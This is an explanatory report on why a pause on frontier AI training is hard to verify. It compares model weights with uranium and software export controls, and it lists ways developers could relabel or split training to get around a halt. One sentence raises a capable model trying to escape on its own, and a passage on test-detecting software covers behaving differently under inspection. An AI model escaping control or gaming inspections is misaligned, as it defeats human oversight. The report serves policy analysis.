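# Why a Pause on Frontier AI Is Hard to Verify, and What Could Make One Enforceable

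## What is a pause on frontier AI, and what does it mean to verify one?

A pause, or moratorium, on frontier AI is a halt to specified kinds of work on the most capable AI models, for a set time or until some condition holds. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. The frontier moves as models improve, so a rule that names a particular model soon goes out of date. People who call for a pause usually want time to test and secure the models or to let governments write rules for them. Verifying a pause means showing that the work has stopped, with evidence that a suspicious competitor or foreign government would accept.

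Much of the difficulty comes from the word "work", which covers several different activities in developing a model. A halt can apply to one of them while the others continue.

### How a frontier model is made

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. The weights are stored in computer files, and anyone with the files and suitable chips can copy or run the model. Training sets the weights. A program gives the model an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The computation that produces or improves a set of weights is called a training run. Engineers measure a run's size by its compute, the amount of calculation it uses, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as one multiplication).

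Before any large training run, researchers experiment with new designs, data and training methods on small models, where a failed idea wastes few resources. The ideas that survive go into pre-training, the first large stage, in which the model learns from a broad collection of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes pre-training as the most expensive and time-consuming stage, and the one that gives a model its basic abilities. Post-training covers the later stages that improve the result. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to favor whatever scored well. The company's staff can then use the model internally, and the company may later release it to customers. Running a finished model to answer requests is called inference, and it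 happens both during internal use and after release. The stages don't always follow this order, since a developer can always take old weights and post-train them further.

A pause could apply to any of these stages. The widest version would stop the experiments too. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a group that studies where AI development is heading, Lifland (2026) wants companies to pause all AI research and development as soon as possible. A halt on pre-training is much narrower. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, chose that version when it postponed its next pre-training run in late 2026. According to UA.News, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that smaller research continued and would make up part of the lost time. A halt on post-training would stop a company from improving the models it has already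 pre-trained, which it could otherwise keep doing after giving up pre-training.

Internal use belongs on the list because AI models now do part of the work of building their successors. In the extreme form, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, a model builds better versions of itself without human guidance. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, cites OpenAI's estimate that its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. A rule that kept a new model out of such research would slow the next model without restricting any training run. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic is trying such a rule on itself for 14 days after it finishes training each model that advances the frontier. A halt on release, the last stage in the chain, keeps a model from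 customers but does not restrict any earlier stage.

None of these halts requires shutting down existing chatbots. As Rodriguez points out, companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and the public could keep using today's. Data centers would stay busy running those models (inference) during a pause, so a verifier couldn't tell whether a company was complying just from seeing its data centers in use.

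### Pause, pacing, delay and ban

People often confuse a pause with three milder measures. One is "pacing", which Amodei (2026), in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes as building AI at a rate that leaves companies time to align their models (make them behave as intended) and safeguard them. He says outright that this does not mean halting training. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, took the same position. He wants progress to be "slower than it otherwise could be", according to an Associated Press report that the Los Angeles Times ran as *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

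That phrase is hard to check because nobody can observe how fast a company would otherwise have moved. A promise about pace can be checked only once someone turns it into a rule about dates or quantities, such as a waiting period between two events or a ceiling on the compute used for one model. Even then, the rule may limit the wrong quantity. Rodriguez compares the compute ceiling to a limit on a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine.

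To verify a strict pause, a verifier has to establish that no developer is carrying out a forbidden training run, not measure how fast developers are progressing. Finding one such run shows that a developer broke the pause, but no single observation can show that every developer complied. The verifier therefore has to check all the places where a run could be happening, or enough of them that a cheat would expect to get caught.

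Outsiders can check a release delay far more easily, since anyone with an account can see whether a product is on sale. But this tells them little, because the weights exist by then and the company may be using the model internally. Rodriguez adds that hackers could steal the model, or that a capable enough one might try to escape on its own. A ban on certain uses, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, also leaves training unrestricted. To check such a ban, testers can send the model forbidden requests and see whether it refuses, and inspectors could go through records of how customers use it, but counting chips would be almost no help.

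Amodei has ranked such measures by how hard it would be for the United States and its adversaries to agree on them. According to the Los Angeles Times, he considers a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses the most feasible, followed by testing before release, then a "speed limit" on self-improving models, and finally full pacing or a pause. Verifying these measures seems to get harder in the same order, because each one requires a verifier to know more than the last about what goes on inside companies before they have anything to sell.

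### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Suppose a town bans lawn watering during a drought. Monitoring means having an employee read the water meters every week. If one house's water use jumps, the owner may have run the sprinkler, but a pipe may also have burst, or relatives may have come to stay. Verification means working out the cause and deciding whether the owner broke the rule. Enforcement means fining the owner or shutting off the water.

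The town can fail at any one of these. Accurate meters are of little use if nobody can tell a burst pipe from a sprinkler, and they don't record water that a house draws from its own well. Even a correct finding changes nothing if the town has no power to fine.

The same division holds for AI. Monitoring could mean collecting power readings, chip records or interviews with staff. Verification means judging from that material whether a developer has kept the rule, and enforcement means acting on a breach. Amodei's September essay proposes embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's, and he calls them the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable. He would have them check whether the company follows its commitments and report incidents, which covers monitoring and verification but not enforcement. A regulator, a court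 or the company itself would have to hold the power to stop a training run.

### The open letter of March 2023

The best-known call for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. It called on all AI labs to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors. The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly. The signatories, eventually more than 31,000, said they did not want a pause on AI development in general.

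"More powerful than GPT-4" is hard to apply to a model that does not exist yet. Nine days after the letter, the Future of Life Institute addressed this problem in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It suggested that a pause could cover training runs above some threshold of total computation, which it considered a good proxy for power, but it gave no figure. It also noted that very few actors could train such models, so there would have been few companies to watch.

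The letter includes very little about how anyone would check the halt. It calls for developers and policymakers to set up tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, but in parallel with the pause, so the six months would have begun before the means of verifying them existed. The Institute cited recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different sources, as a precedent. Scientists had halted experiments over safety worries, and the Asilomar conference of 1975 set the rules for resuming. This is decent evidence that researchers can agree to stop, but weaker evidence about companies that compete for customers and investors and have reason to doubt each other's word.

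No such pause followed, as Marketplace's *You realized the AI you’re creating may be dangerous. Now what?* (2023) noted about seven months later. In that interview, Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI called the letter's proposal "not particularly realistic". He preferred a plan in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities and, if one model failed, every frontier developer would pause for as long as the problem lasted. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper he co-wrote on this plan, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Schuett still saw two large obstacles: the tests were not reliable enough, and a contract among rival labs to pause together would probably break antitrust law.

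Amodei has since raised a different objection to the 2023 letter, that a pause made little sense when nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He argues that the models of that period were too weak to show the behaviour safety researchers needed to study. By September 2026 he thought this had changed.

### From the staff letter to December 2026

The next widely signed letter came from employees of frontier AI developers, who published a short statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text with 1,224 signatures, and Willison (2026) gives 1,324 a few days later. The signatories wrote that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an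 international effort to develop those tools.

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the employees, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they wanted the option of a slowdown, with a third party to support it, rather than a pause. They wanted the means of checking a halt first and left the halt itself open, whereas the 2023 signatories wanted both immediately. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, complained that the employees' statement understated the danger. Its vague wording probably helped attract signatories, and Zvi defends it for that reason. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text. Zvi quotes a count, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that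 nearly 10% of staff signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind lab.

By early December 2026, calls for pacing had become common, but there was still no binding pause. Every delay was voluntary, and a company could resume the work when it chose. Siegler (2026) had observed in August, in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, that no formal agreement to pause or slow down existed. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on one Saturday in September. OpenAI delayed training of its most powerful models that month after a security failure, and Anthropic moved its next pre-training run from November to January at the earliest, according to Lotz. Amodei still thought a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", a view that Lifland quotes and disagrees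 with.

### What a verifier has to find out

Verifying a future pause will require knowing what the rule forbids, who could be doing it, and what trace it would leave. The wording of the rule affects how early a violation can be detected. An inspector could in principle catch a training run that exceeds a FLOP limit while it is in progress, but could check a ban on systems more powerful than GPT-4 only after at least some of the training, when a system's capabilities can be measured.

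Doing the paused work takes chips, skilled staff and, for post-training, a copy of an existing model's weights. In 2023 the Institute could describe the group able to do it as a handful of companies. A rule that also covered post-training or small experiments would apply to many more people, most of them unknown to inspectors.

The traces these activities leave differ just as widely. Pre-training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialized chips working together in large data centers, which are hard to hide and use a great deal of electricity. An experiment on a few dozen chips, or a copied file of weights, may leave nothing an outsider would notice.

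## Why is software harder to restrict than physical goods?

People who want a verifiable halt on AI often look to nuclear arms control as a precedent, because inspectors have tracked nuclear material for more than fifty years. The comparison works reasonably well for the large data centers where companies train AI models, but poorly for the weights of the trained models.

### Enriched uranium and model weights

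Enriching uranium raises its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. Lightly enriched uranium fuels power stations and highly enriched uranium can make a bomb, so inspectors have to track the material even in peaceful use. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how this works under the nonproliferation treaties. States declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material, and international inspectors then measure it on site, check the layout of the facilities and keep them under surveillance.

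Inspectors can keep accounts of uranium because it has mass. They take the stock at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they measure at the end. A plant that began with 1,000 kilograms, received 200 and shipped 150 should hold 1,050. If the inspectors find 1,020, the operator has to explain where 30 kilograms went. Measurements are never exact, so a very small gap proves little, but a bomb takes kilograms of material.

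Nobody can keep a reliable inventory of model weights. Copying a file leaves the original intact, so an inspector who finds the file where the developer declared it still doesn't know whether other copies exist. Copying also costs almost nothing. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The file can also be sent across a border over a network, whereas uranium has to be moved physically, in containers that customs officers can open and test.

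Enriching uranium to weapons grade also leaves physical evidence. The centrifuges scatter distinctive particles that inspectors can detect from some distance. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Inspectors can't rely on power use instead, because data centers also draw a lot of power for ordinary inference.

Both products need a large factory, and AI may be easier to restrict in this respect. Baker notes that the supply chain for high-end chips is highly concentrated, while uranium sources and processing equipment are relatively spread out.

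Finally, software is harder to recall than physical goods. Governments can ship uranium away or dilute it. Under its 2015 nuclear deal, for example, Iran sent about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. A developer can contain a model's weights by guarding them and letting customers use the model only through its servers. But some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and an "open weights" release is irreversible. The developer can delete the file from its own site, but copies remain on other people's machines, and nobody has a complete list of who holds them.

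Physical goods are not easy to control either. Inspectors can weigh uranium only at facilities they know about. Until the 1990s, nuclear inspectors concentrated on declared facilities, and Baker reports that they repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections.

### Anthropic's comparison with missile silos

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published in June 2026, argues that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. They expect that Anthropic would do so if the other developers at or near the frontier did the same and Anthropic could verify it. Comparing AI with arms control, they write that "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". They add that the inputs to training are general-purpose and that a developer has an enormous incentive to cheat quietly,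 because whoever continues while the others pause could inherit the lead.

The silo comparison is accurate about the activity of training but less accurate about the building where it happens. A silo stays in one place and has one use, so a verifier can do most of the job by finding and counting silos. Baker writes that under some of the US–Soviet treaties, the two sides relied on satellites and presumably spies. A satellite can also photograph a data center large enough for frontier pre-training. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives this as one reason to base verification on computing hardware. But a photograph doesn't show what the chips are calculating, so a developer could run forbidden training in a known data center alongside permitted work. Anthropic's sentence holds without qualification for post-training or small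 experiments, which may not need such a building.

Silos are also among the easiest weapons to find. But Favaro and Clark's own example of successful verification is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles, many of them carried on trucks. The two governments declared their missiles and let each other's inspectors check. Baker counts this system among those with no known major failure. So states have verified limits on mobile weapons, though a missile is still a physical object that inspectors can count.

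The use of general-purpose inputs distinguishes AI from nuclear technology less than it seems to, because a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. Baker lists this dual use as a similarity between the two.

Favaro and Clark also warn that arms-control systems took decades to build and that "We don't have that long." Nuclear history supports the first claim. According to Baker, each of the strongest nuclear systems followed a weaker one, and the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. He concludes that states should build an incomplete system early, with the legal authority to expand it quickly when they want to. That would save time later, but governments would have to start before they had agreed on a pause.

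### US controls on encryption

Governments have also tried to restrict software itself. For much of the 1990s, the United States tried to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Officials feared that foreign governments, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide their communications from American intelligence. The government classed encryption software as a munition, which made exporting it without a license a felony.

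In June 1991 an American programmer, Philip Zimmermann, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. He published it inside the United States and it then spread all over the world, according to the *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, his statement for a later court case. The Customs Service investigated him for three years. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without giving a reason, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted*. By then, critics were calling the law on exporting encryption unenforceable because the technology already circulated worldwide.

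They also pointed out that anyone could legally send the same code abroad on paper. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's complete source code, the text that programmers write and read, as a $55 book in a font that a scanner could recognise. A reader overseas could scan the pages and rebuild the working program. Zimmermann recounts that the publisher asked the State Department to confirm that the book was exempt and never got an answer. The government had allowed the export of a different book but ruled that a floppy disk holding essentially the same code was a defense article, so the restriction depended on the medium rather than the information.

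Daniel Bernstein challenged the controls in court after the State Department told him that he needed a license to publish Snuffle, an encryption method he had devised as a doctoral student at Berkeley. In May 1999 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled in his favour in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. The judges reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to other people, and that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion over who could publish. They concluded that the licensing system was a prior restraint, a form of censorship before publication that American courts very rarely allow.

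The ruling did not survive, although people often remember the case as having settled that code is speech. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, that the government changed the rules before the rehearing, and that Bernstein lost in 2003 because he no longer had standing to sue. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. It is much less clear whether that protection extends to model weights, because the Ninth Circuit stressed that source code is meant for people to read, and people don't read a model's trillion weights for the ideas in them.

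The U.S. government dropped most of its controls on encryption exports in January 2000. Under the Department of Commerce's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), companies could export encryption of any strength to private customers abroad, usually after a technical review. Anyone could post unrestricted open source code online without a review, as long as they emailed the government a copy or the web address. Exporters still needed a license to sell many products to foreign governments, and the embargoes on countries such as Iran and North Korea continued.

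The controls did restrain companies that had sales to lose, though they had much less effect on individuals who were giving software away. Until the 2000 rule let them use longer keys, companies had evidently been exporting products with only 40-bit or 56-bit keys to satisfy the government, even while PGP was free to anyone with an internet connection. Each added bit doubles the number of keys that an eavesdropper may have to try, so a 40-bit key is 2^24, or about 17 million, times quicker to guess than a 64-bit key.

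### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

The next attempt targeted companies from the start. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that agree on lists of weapons and sensitive technology, which each member then controls under its own export law. In December 2013 the members added to the lists tools connected with "intrusion software", meaning software that gets past a device's defences to take data from it or change how it runs. They were worried about firms that sold spyware to repressive governments.

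The members avoided one of the problems with the encryption rules. They listed the systems for creating, delivering and controlling intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. Listing the software would have made anyone who crossed a border with an infected phone an exporter.

That last item caused problems for security researchers. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program often writes code that exploits it, to prove that the flaw is real, and sends the code to the program's maker, who may be in another country. In the wording of a rule, this looks much like what a spyware company does, though the purpose is different. When the US Commerce Department proposed its own version of the controls in May 2015, security companies and researchers objected that they would need licenses to warn each other about attacks. The department dropped the draft and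 took the issue back to the other members. In December 2017, the members exempted the disclosure of vulnerabilities and the response to cyber incidents. The United States didn't publish its revised rule until October 2021, nearly eight years after the original agreement.

Governments could still use the controls against a known seller. In 2016 Italy revoked the general export license of Hacking Team, a spyware company in Milan, which then had to seek approval for individual sales outside the European Union. But the controls could not restrict a vendor in a country that had not adopted them, or code already posted online.

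A pause would face the same problem of definition. A rule against "research that advances frontier capabilities" could also prohibit safety research, which involves training and modifying models to study how they fail. If safety research were exempt, a developer could continue other work by calling it safety research.

### Exporting model weights

In January 2025 the Commerce Department applied export law to model weights for the first time. Its rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, required a license to export the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with at least 10^26 operations. It exempted open weights, which anyone could already download. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, so each stronger open release would have reduced what the rule covered.

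In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the department announced that it would rescind it and would not enforce it in the meantime. Older controls on exports of AI chips stayed in place. If the weights rule had survived, it could have stopped an American company from placing its best model in a foreign data center without permission. It would have done little to prevent theft, because thieves would ignore the license requirement.

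On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered even the company's own foreign employees. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later, the department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) records that the department ended the controls on 30 June.

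The government was able to withdraw a product worldwide this quickly because Anthropic had kept the weights on servers under its control. If the company had published them, the same order could have done little more than stop further downloads from its own site. Customers could see that the models were no longer available to them, but not whether anyone inside Anthropic was still running them.

The order's legal basis was also shaky. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009 to 2014, in which the Commerce Department treated remote use of cloud software as outside export law. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order. A future pause that depended on export law could face the same challenge.

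### Volkswagen's emissions software

Even if an inspector gets access to the software, a program can behave one way during the inspection and another way afterwards, as the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did for years. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency reported that the software used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running to detect official emissions tests. It turned the emission controls fully on during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars gave off up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

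Researchers at West Virginia University had uncovered the discrepancy by fitting measuring equipment to the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They did not need to read the code, because the exhaust was a physical output that they could measure outside the official test.

Nuclear inspectors can take physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms-control verification relies on such measurements, which trained experts can check independently against objective standards. AI has nothing comparable for detecting harmful behaviour before it happens. Researchers are trying to work out what a model is doing from its internal numbers, but their methods don't yet give answers that all experts would accept.

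Evidence of a pause is doubtful if it comes only from the developer's own software. A program meant to log every training job could leave some out. An inspector could read the program's code, but would also have to confirm that the data center ran the same code on days when no inspector was there.

### Where the encryption comparison breaks down

Governments may have more success restricting frontier AI than encryption, because training frontier AI requires scarce, specialised chips. Zimmermann could write PGP himself and any personal computer could run it, so the government had nothing comparable to withhold. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for an international halt, concedes in *Implementing a Pause internationally* that software "can be copied and distributed very easily", and therefore wants governments to control the hardware. It estimates that GPT-4 was trained on 25,000 chips costing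 $10,000 each, or $250 million in total.

Muhammad Amir, a security researcher at Deakin University, doubts that this gives anyone enough control. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, he argues that data, algorithms, compute and talent are all distributed across the world economy, and that "You cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor." He is right about models, but compute should be treated separately from data and algorithms. The UN Scientific Advisory Board makes this distinction because data and algorithms are easily copied while chips are physical objects, and it says that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Amir's better evidence is that China's chipmaker SMIC was producing fairly advanced chips within a year of the United States tightening its controls. That is a reason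 to expect the chip bottleneck to loosen over time, but it doesn't show that it has gone.

Baker's conclusion about AI is more hopeful than Amir's. He thinks that, with substantial preparation, verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons. But his conclusion covers only training on large numbers of specialised chips, and he assumes that engineers will develop secure ways to check those chips without exposing companies' secrets.

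Hardware requirements therefore make a ban on *producing* new frontier models the most enforceable of the possible restrictions. A violator needs a large installation for weeks or months, which gives inspectors time to find it. Restrictions on smaller jobs are harder to enforce, and post-training an existing model can require far less hardware than creating one. This ranking would not hold for ordinary software. A ban on writing encryption programs, for example, would have been nearly impossible to enforce, because a graduate student could write one at a desk.

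Governments can enforce a ban on *distributing* a model against a company that has an office, customers and a reputation to protect, as the weakened encryption exports and the June 2026 order show. But the ban has to take effect before the weights get out, because one leak or deliberate release can undo it, and punishing the person responsible won't retrieve the copies.

A ban on possessing weights is the hardest to enforce. Inspectors would have to search storage drives worldwide for a file that its owner can rename or encrypt. They would be more likely to catch someone using the model on a large scale, because that takes a lot of chips. The difficulty of policing possession matters even for a pause that covers only new training, because a developer that stops training still has the weights of every model it has already built. It could promise to delete them, but no inspector could confirm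 that it had deleted every copy.

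## How could a developer halt work in name and continue it under another?

Suppose a rule forbids a company from training "Model 6". The company still has the weights of Model 5, so it trains that model for another four months and releases the result as Model 5.5. Whether it has broken the rule depends on whether "Model 6" means a product sold under that name, a new pre-training run, or any model more capable than Model 5.

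A company could exploit this kind of ambiguity in several ways. These are hypothetical, because no developer has yet been subject to a binding pause. In the documented cases, companies chose labels that affected what they had to disclose or what their critics could hold them to, which is less serious than evading a pause.

### Routes around a halt

Renaming a model takes the least effort, because version numbers follow no common standard. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (a published safety report, also called a model card) lists six models under that name and pairs each with a different older model. For instance, the main one succeeds GPT-4o, and the "thinking" one succeeds o3. Another, gpt-5-thinking-pro, is the thinking model with a setting that makes it do more computation for each answer. So one name can cover several models, and a new name may involve no new training. The fact that GPT-5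 replaced GPT-4o also doesn't establish whether OpenAI built one from the other's weights.

Dividing a training run is also easy. Engineers regularly save a model's weights during training so that a hardware failure doesn't destroy weeks of work, and they can restart from any saved copy. A company could stop at one of these copies, close the project and start a new one from the same weights. The chips would do nearly the same calculations as in one long run, but the company's records would show two shorter runs.

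A company could also relabel the work as safety training, product maintenance or inference. Safety training and capability training use the same methods, and the same job can serve both purposes. Training a model to follow instructions more closely, for example, makes it safer in some respects and more useful to customers. Product maintenance can also improve capabilities, since fixing a model's programming mistakes makes it a better programmer. Reinforcement learning can pass for inference because the model spends much of its time answering practice problems. Anthropic's 14-day rule on using new models for research exempts safety work, and Tech Trenches, a software engineer's blog, objects that the company itself decides what counts as safety work.

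A developer could also move the work to another company or country. A rule that binds a named company may not bind its sister company or a contractor, and one country's rule may not apply to a data center abroad.

Finally, a company could stop releasing models but keep training them. It would not have to relabel anything, because outsiders tend to notice products, and "we have paused our next model" could mean that the company has paused either training or release.

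Companies already do most of these things for ordinary reasons. They retrain old models, spread projects across subsidiaries and run safety experiments that also teach them how to build better models. Finding such work during a pause would therefore not prove deceit, and an inspector would need a rule that covers the work whatever the company calls it.

### GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate card (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). This was defensible, since OpenAI had stronger models at the time, but GPT-4.1 was better than GPT-4o at some tasks. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, paid graders preferred websites built by GPT-4.1 to those built by GPT-4o 80% of the time. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI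 Project told TechCrunch that the improvements made a safety report more important.

Some safety results appeared later, when OpenAI brought the model to ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reported that it had scored 0.23 on StrongReject, a test of how well a model resists attempts to get around its safeguards, which was worse than GPT-4o-mini or o3. System cards were voluntary, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told TechCrunch, so OpenAI had broken no law. But OpenAI, which would have had to write the system card, also decided whether the model was the kind that needed one.

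Kavukcuoglu (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*, the launch post of 25 March, called Gemini 2.5 Pro Google's most intelligent model and state of the art on many benchmarks, but also an "experimental version". Google published no model card with it. In 2023, Google had pledged at the White House to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, wrote that the new model almost certainly fell under that pledge. Google told them that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

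Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model's launch. In it, Google put off the detailed technical report until the 2.5 series became generally available. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, report that an AI governance expert called the card "meager". The card also describes Gemini 2.5 Pro as the next iteration in the Gemini *2.0* series, which shows that a version number is a poor guide to whether a model belongs to a new series.

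The "experimental" label probably contributed to the delay. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, explains that Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. But Google didn't cite the label in the reply that Nolan and Kahn quote, and it eventually published the report. The case is better evidence about how to draft a pause than about Google's motives. A pause that exempted "experimental" models could have exempted the model Google was advertising as its best.

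On 13 April 2023, three weeks after the open letter that called for a pause, Sam Altman spoke by video at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology event. Gizmodo quotes him on whether OpenAI was training GPT-5: "We are not, and won’t for some time". That may well have been true, but the letter had asked for a halt on training any system more powerful than GPT-4, whatever its name. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* reports that he said at the same event that OpenAI was "doing other things on top of GPT-4" that raised safety issues the letter had left out. He also expected the era of ever-larger models to end. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*, quotes his prediction that "we’ll make them better in other ways".

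Altman volunteered all this in public, but his answer shows that a company can truthfully deny training a named model while still doing work that a pause was meant to stop. OpenAI could have passed an inspection that covered only GPT-5.

### Three products under one limit

A limit on compute applies whatever a project is called, but a developer can still split the work into separate training runs. Suppose a pause forbids training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a company trains a model called Alpha with 9×10^25. The company continues training from Alpha's weights with another 9×10^25 and sells the result as Beta. It then does the same to Beta and sells the result as Gamma, which has taken 2.7×10^26 FLOP in total even though each run stayed under the limit.

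| Product | Starting weights | New compute (FLOP) | Total in its lineage (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | Random | 9×10^25 | 9×10^25 |
| Beta | Alpha's | 9×10^25 | 1.8×10^26 |
| Gamma | Beta's | 9×10^25 | 2.7×10^26 |

If inspectors count only the new compute used for each product, each one is 10% under the limit. But Gamma's weights took 2.7 times the permitted amount in total. Gamma might be somewhat weaker than a model planned from the start as a single run of that size, but the company would have kept making progress throughout the pause.

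The remedy is to count compute by lineage, adding what went into a model to what went into all the earlier models whose weights it was built from. Beta would then start at 9×10^25 and reach the limit after only 10^25 more, a ninth of the way through its planned run. The company would have to stop there and could not go on to train Gamma.

Counting by lineage does not penalise a company for training several unrelated models. If Alpha, Beta and Gamma had each started from random weights, the company would have used the same 2.7×10^26 in total, but no model would have exceeded the limit. A pause could also include a separate cap on a company's total.

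### How California and the European Union define a model

Two legal texts already use roughly this counting method. Both impose safety and reporting duties but do not forbid training, so their drafters had less reason to expect determined evasion than someone drafting a pause would.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier model. (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of data.) Under this definition, Beta would become a frontier model partway through its training, whatever its name.

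The law is weaker when affiliates, meaning companies under common control, split the work. It defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. It combines affiliates' revenues to decide who counts as a "large" developer, but it doesn't combine their compute. If one subsidiary trained Alpha and its sister company turned Alpha into Beta, a lawyer could argue that neither had used 10^26 operations. A court might well reject that argument, but the drafters of a pause could rule it out with one sentence that adds affiliates' compute together.

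SB 53 also gives companies some discretion over labels. A developer has to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Large developers describe in their own safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. Zvi complains that Anthropic wrote one framework for this law and kept a separate policy "for real". "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so a company that stopped releasing models but kept training them would have fewer reports to publish. For models that a large developer uses only internally, the state receives periodic summaries of its risk assessments, which are exempt from public records requests.

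The legislature seems to have foreseen some of this. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, considering, among other things, whether parties other than the developer could verify that a model is covered.

The European Union addresses this problem in how it defines a model. Its AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models certain duties, and adds more for models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how officials intend to apply the Act, treat a model's life as beginning when its large pre-training run begins. Anything the same provider does to the model afterwards, or pays someone else to do, counts as part of the same model. On this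 reading, Alpha, Beta and Gamma are one model, even if a contractor produced Beta.

The guidelines also give regulators early notice. A provider should estimate the total compute before it starts the pre-training run. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. A pause would need a similar rule, because inspections that begin only after training has ended are too late to stop the run. The guidelines are not binding, however. They set out how the Commission will enforce the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

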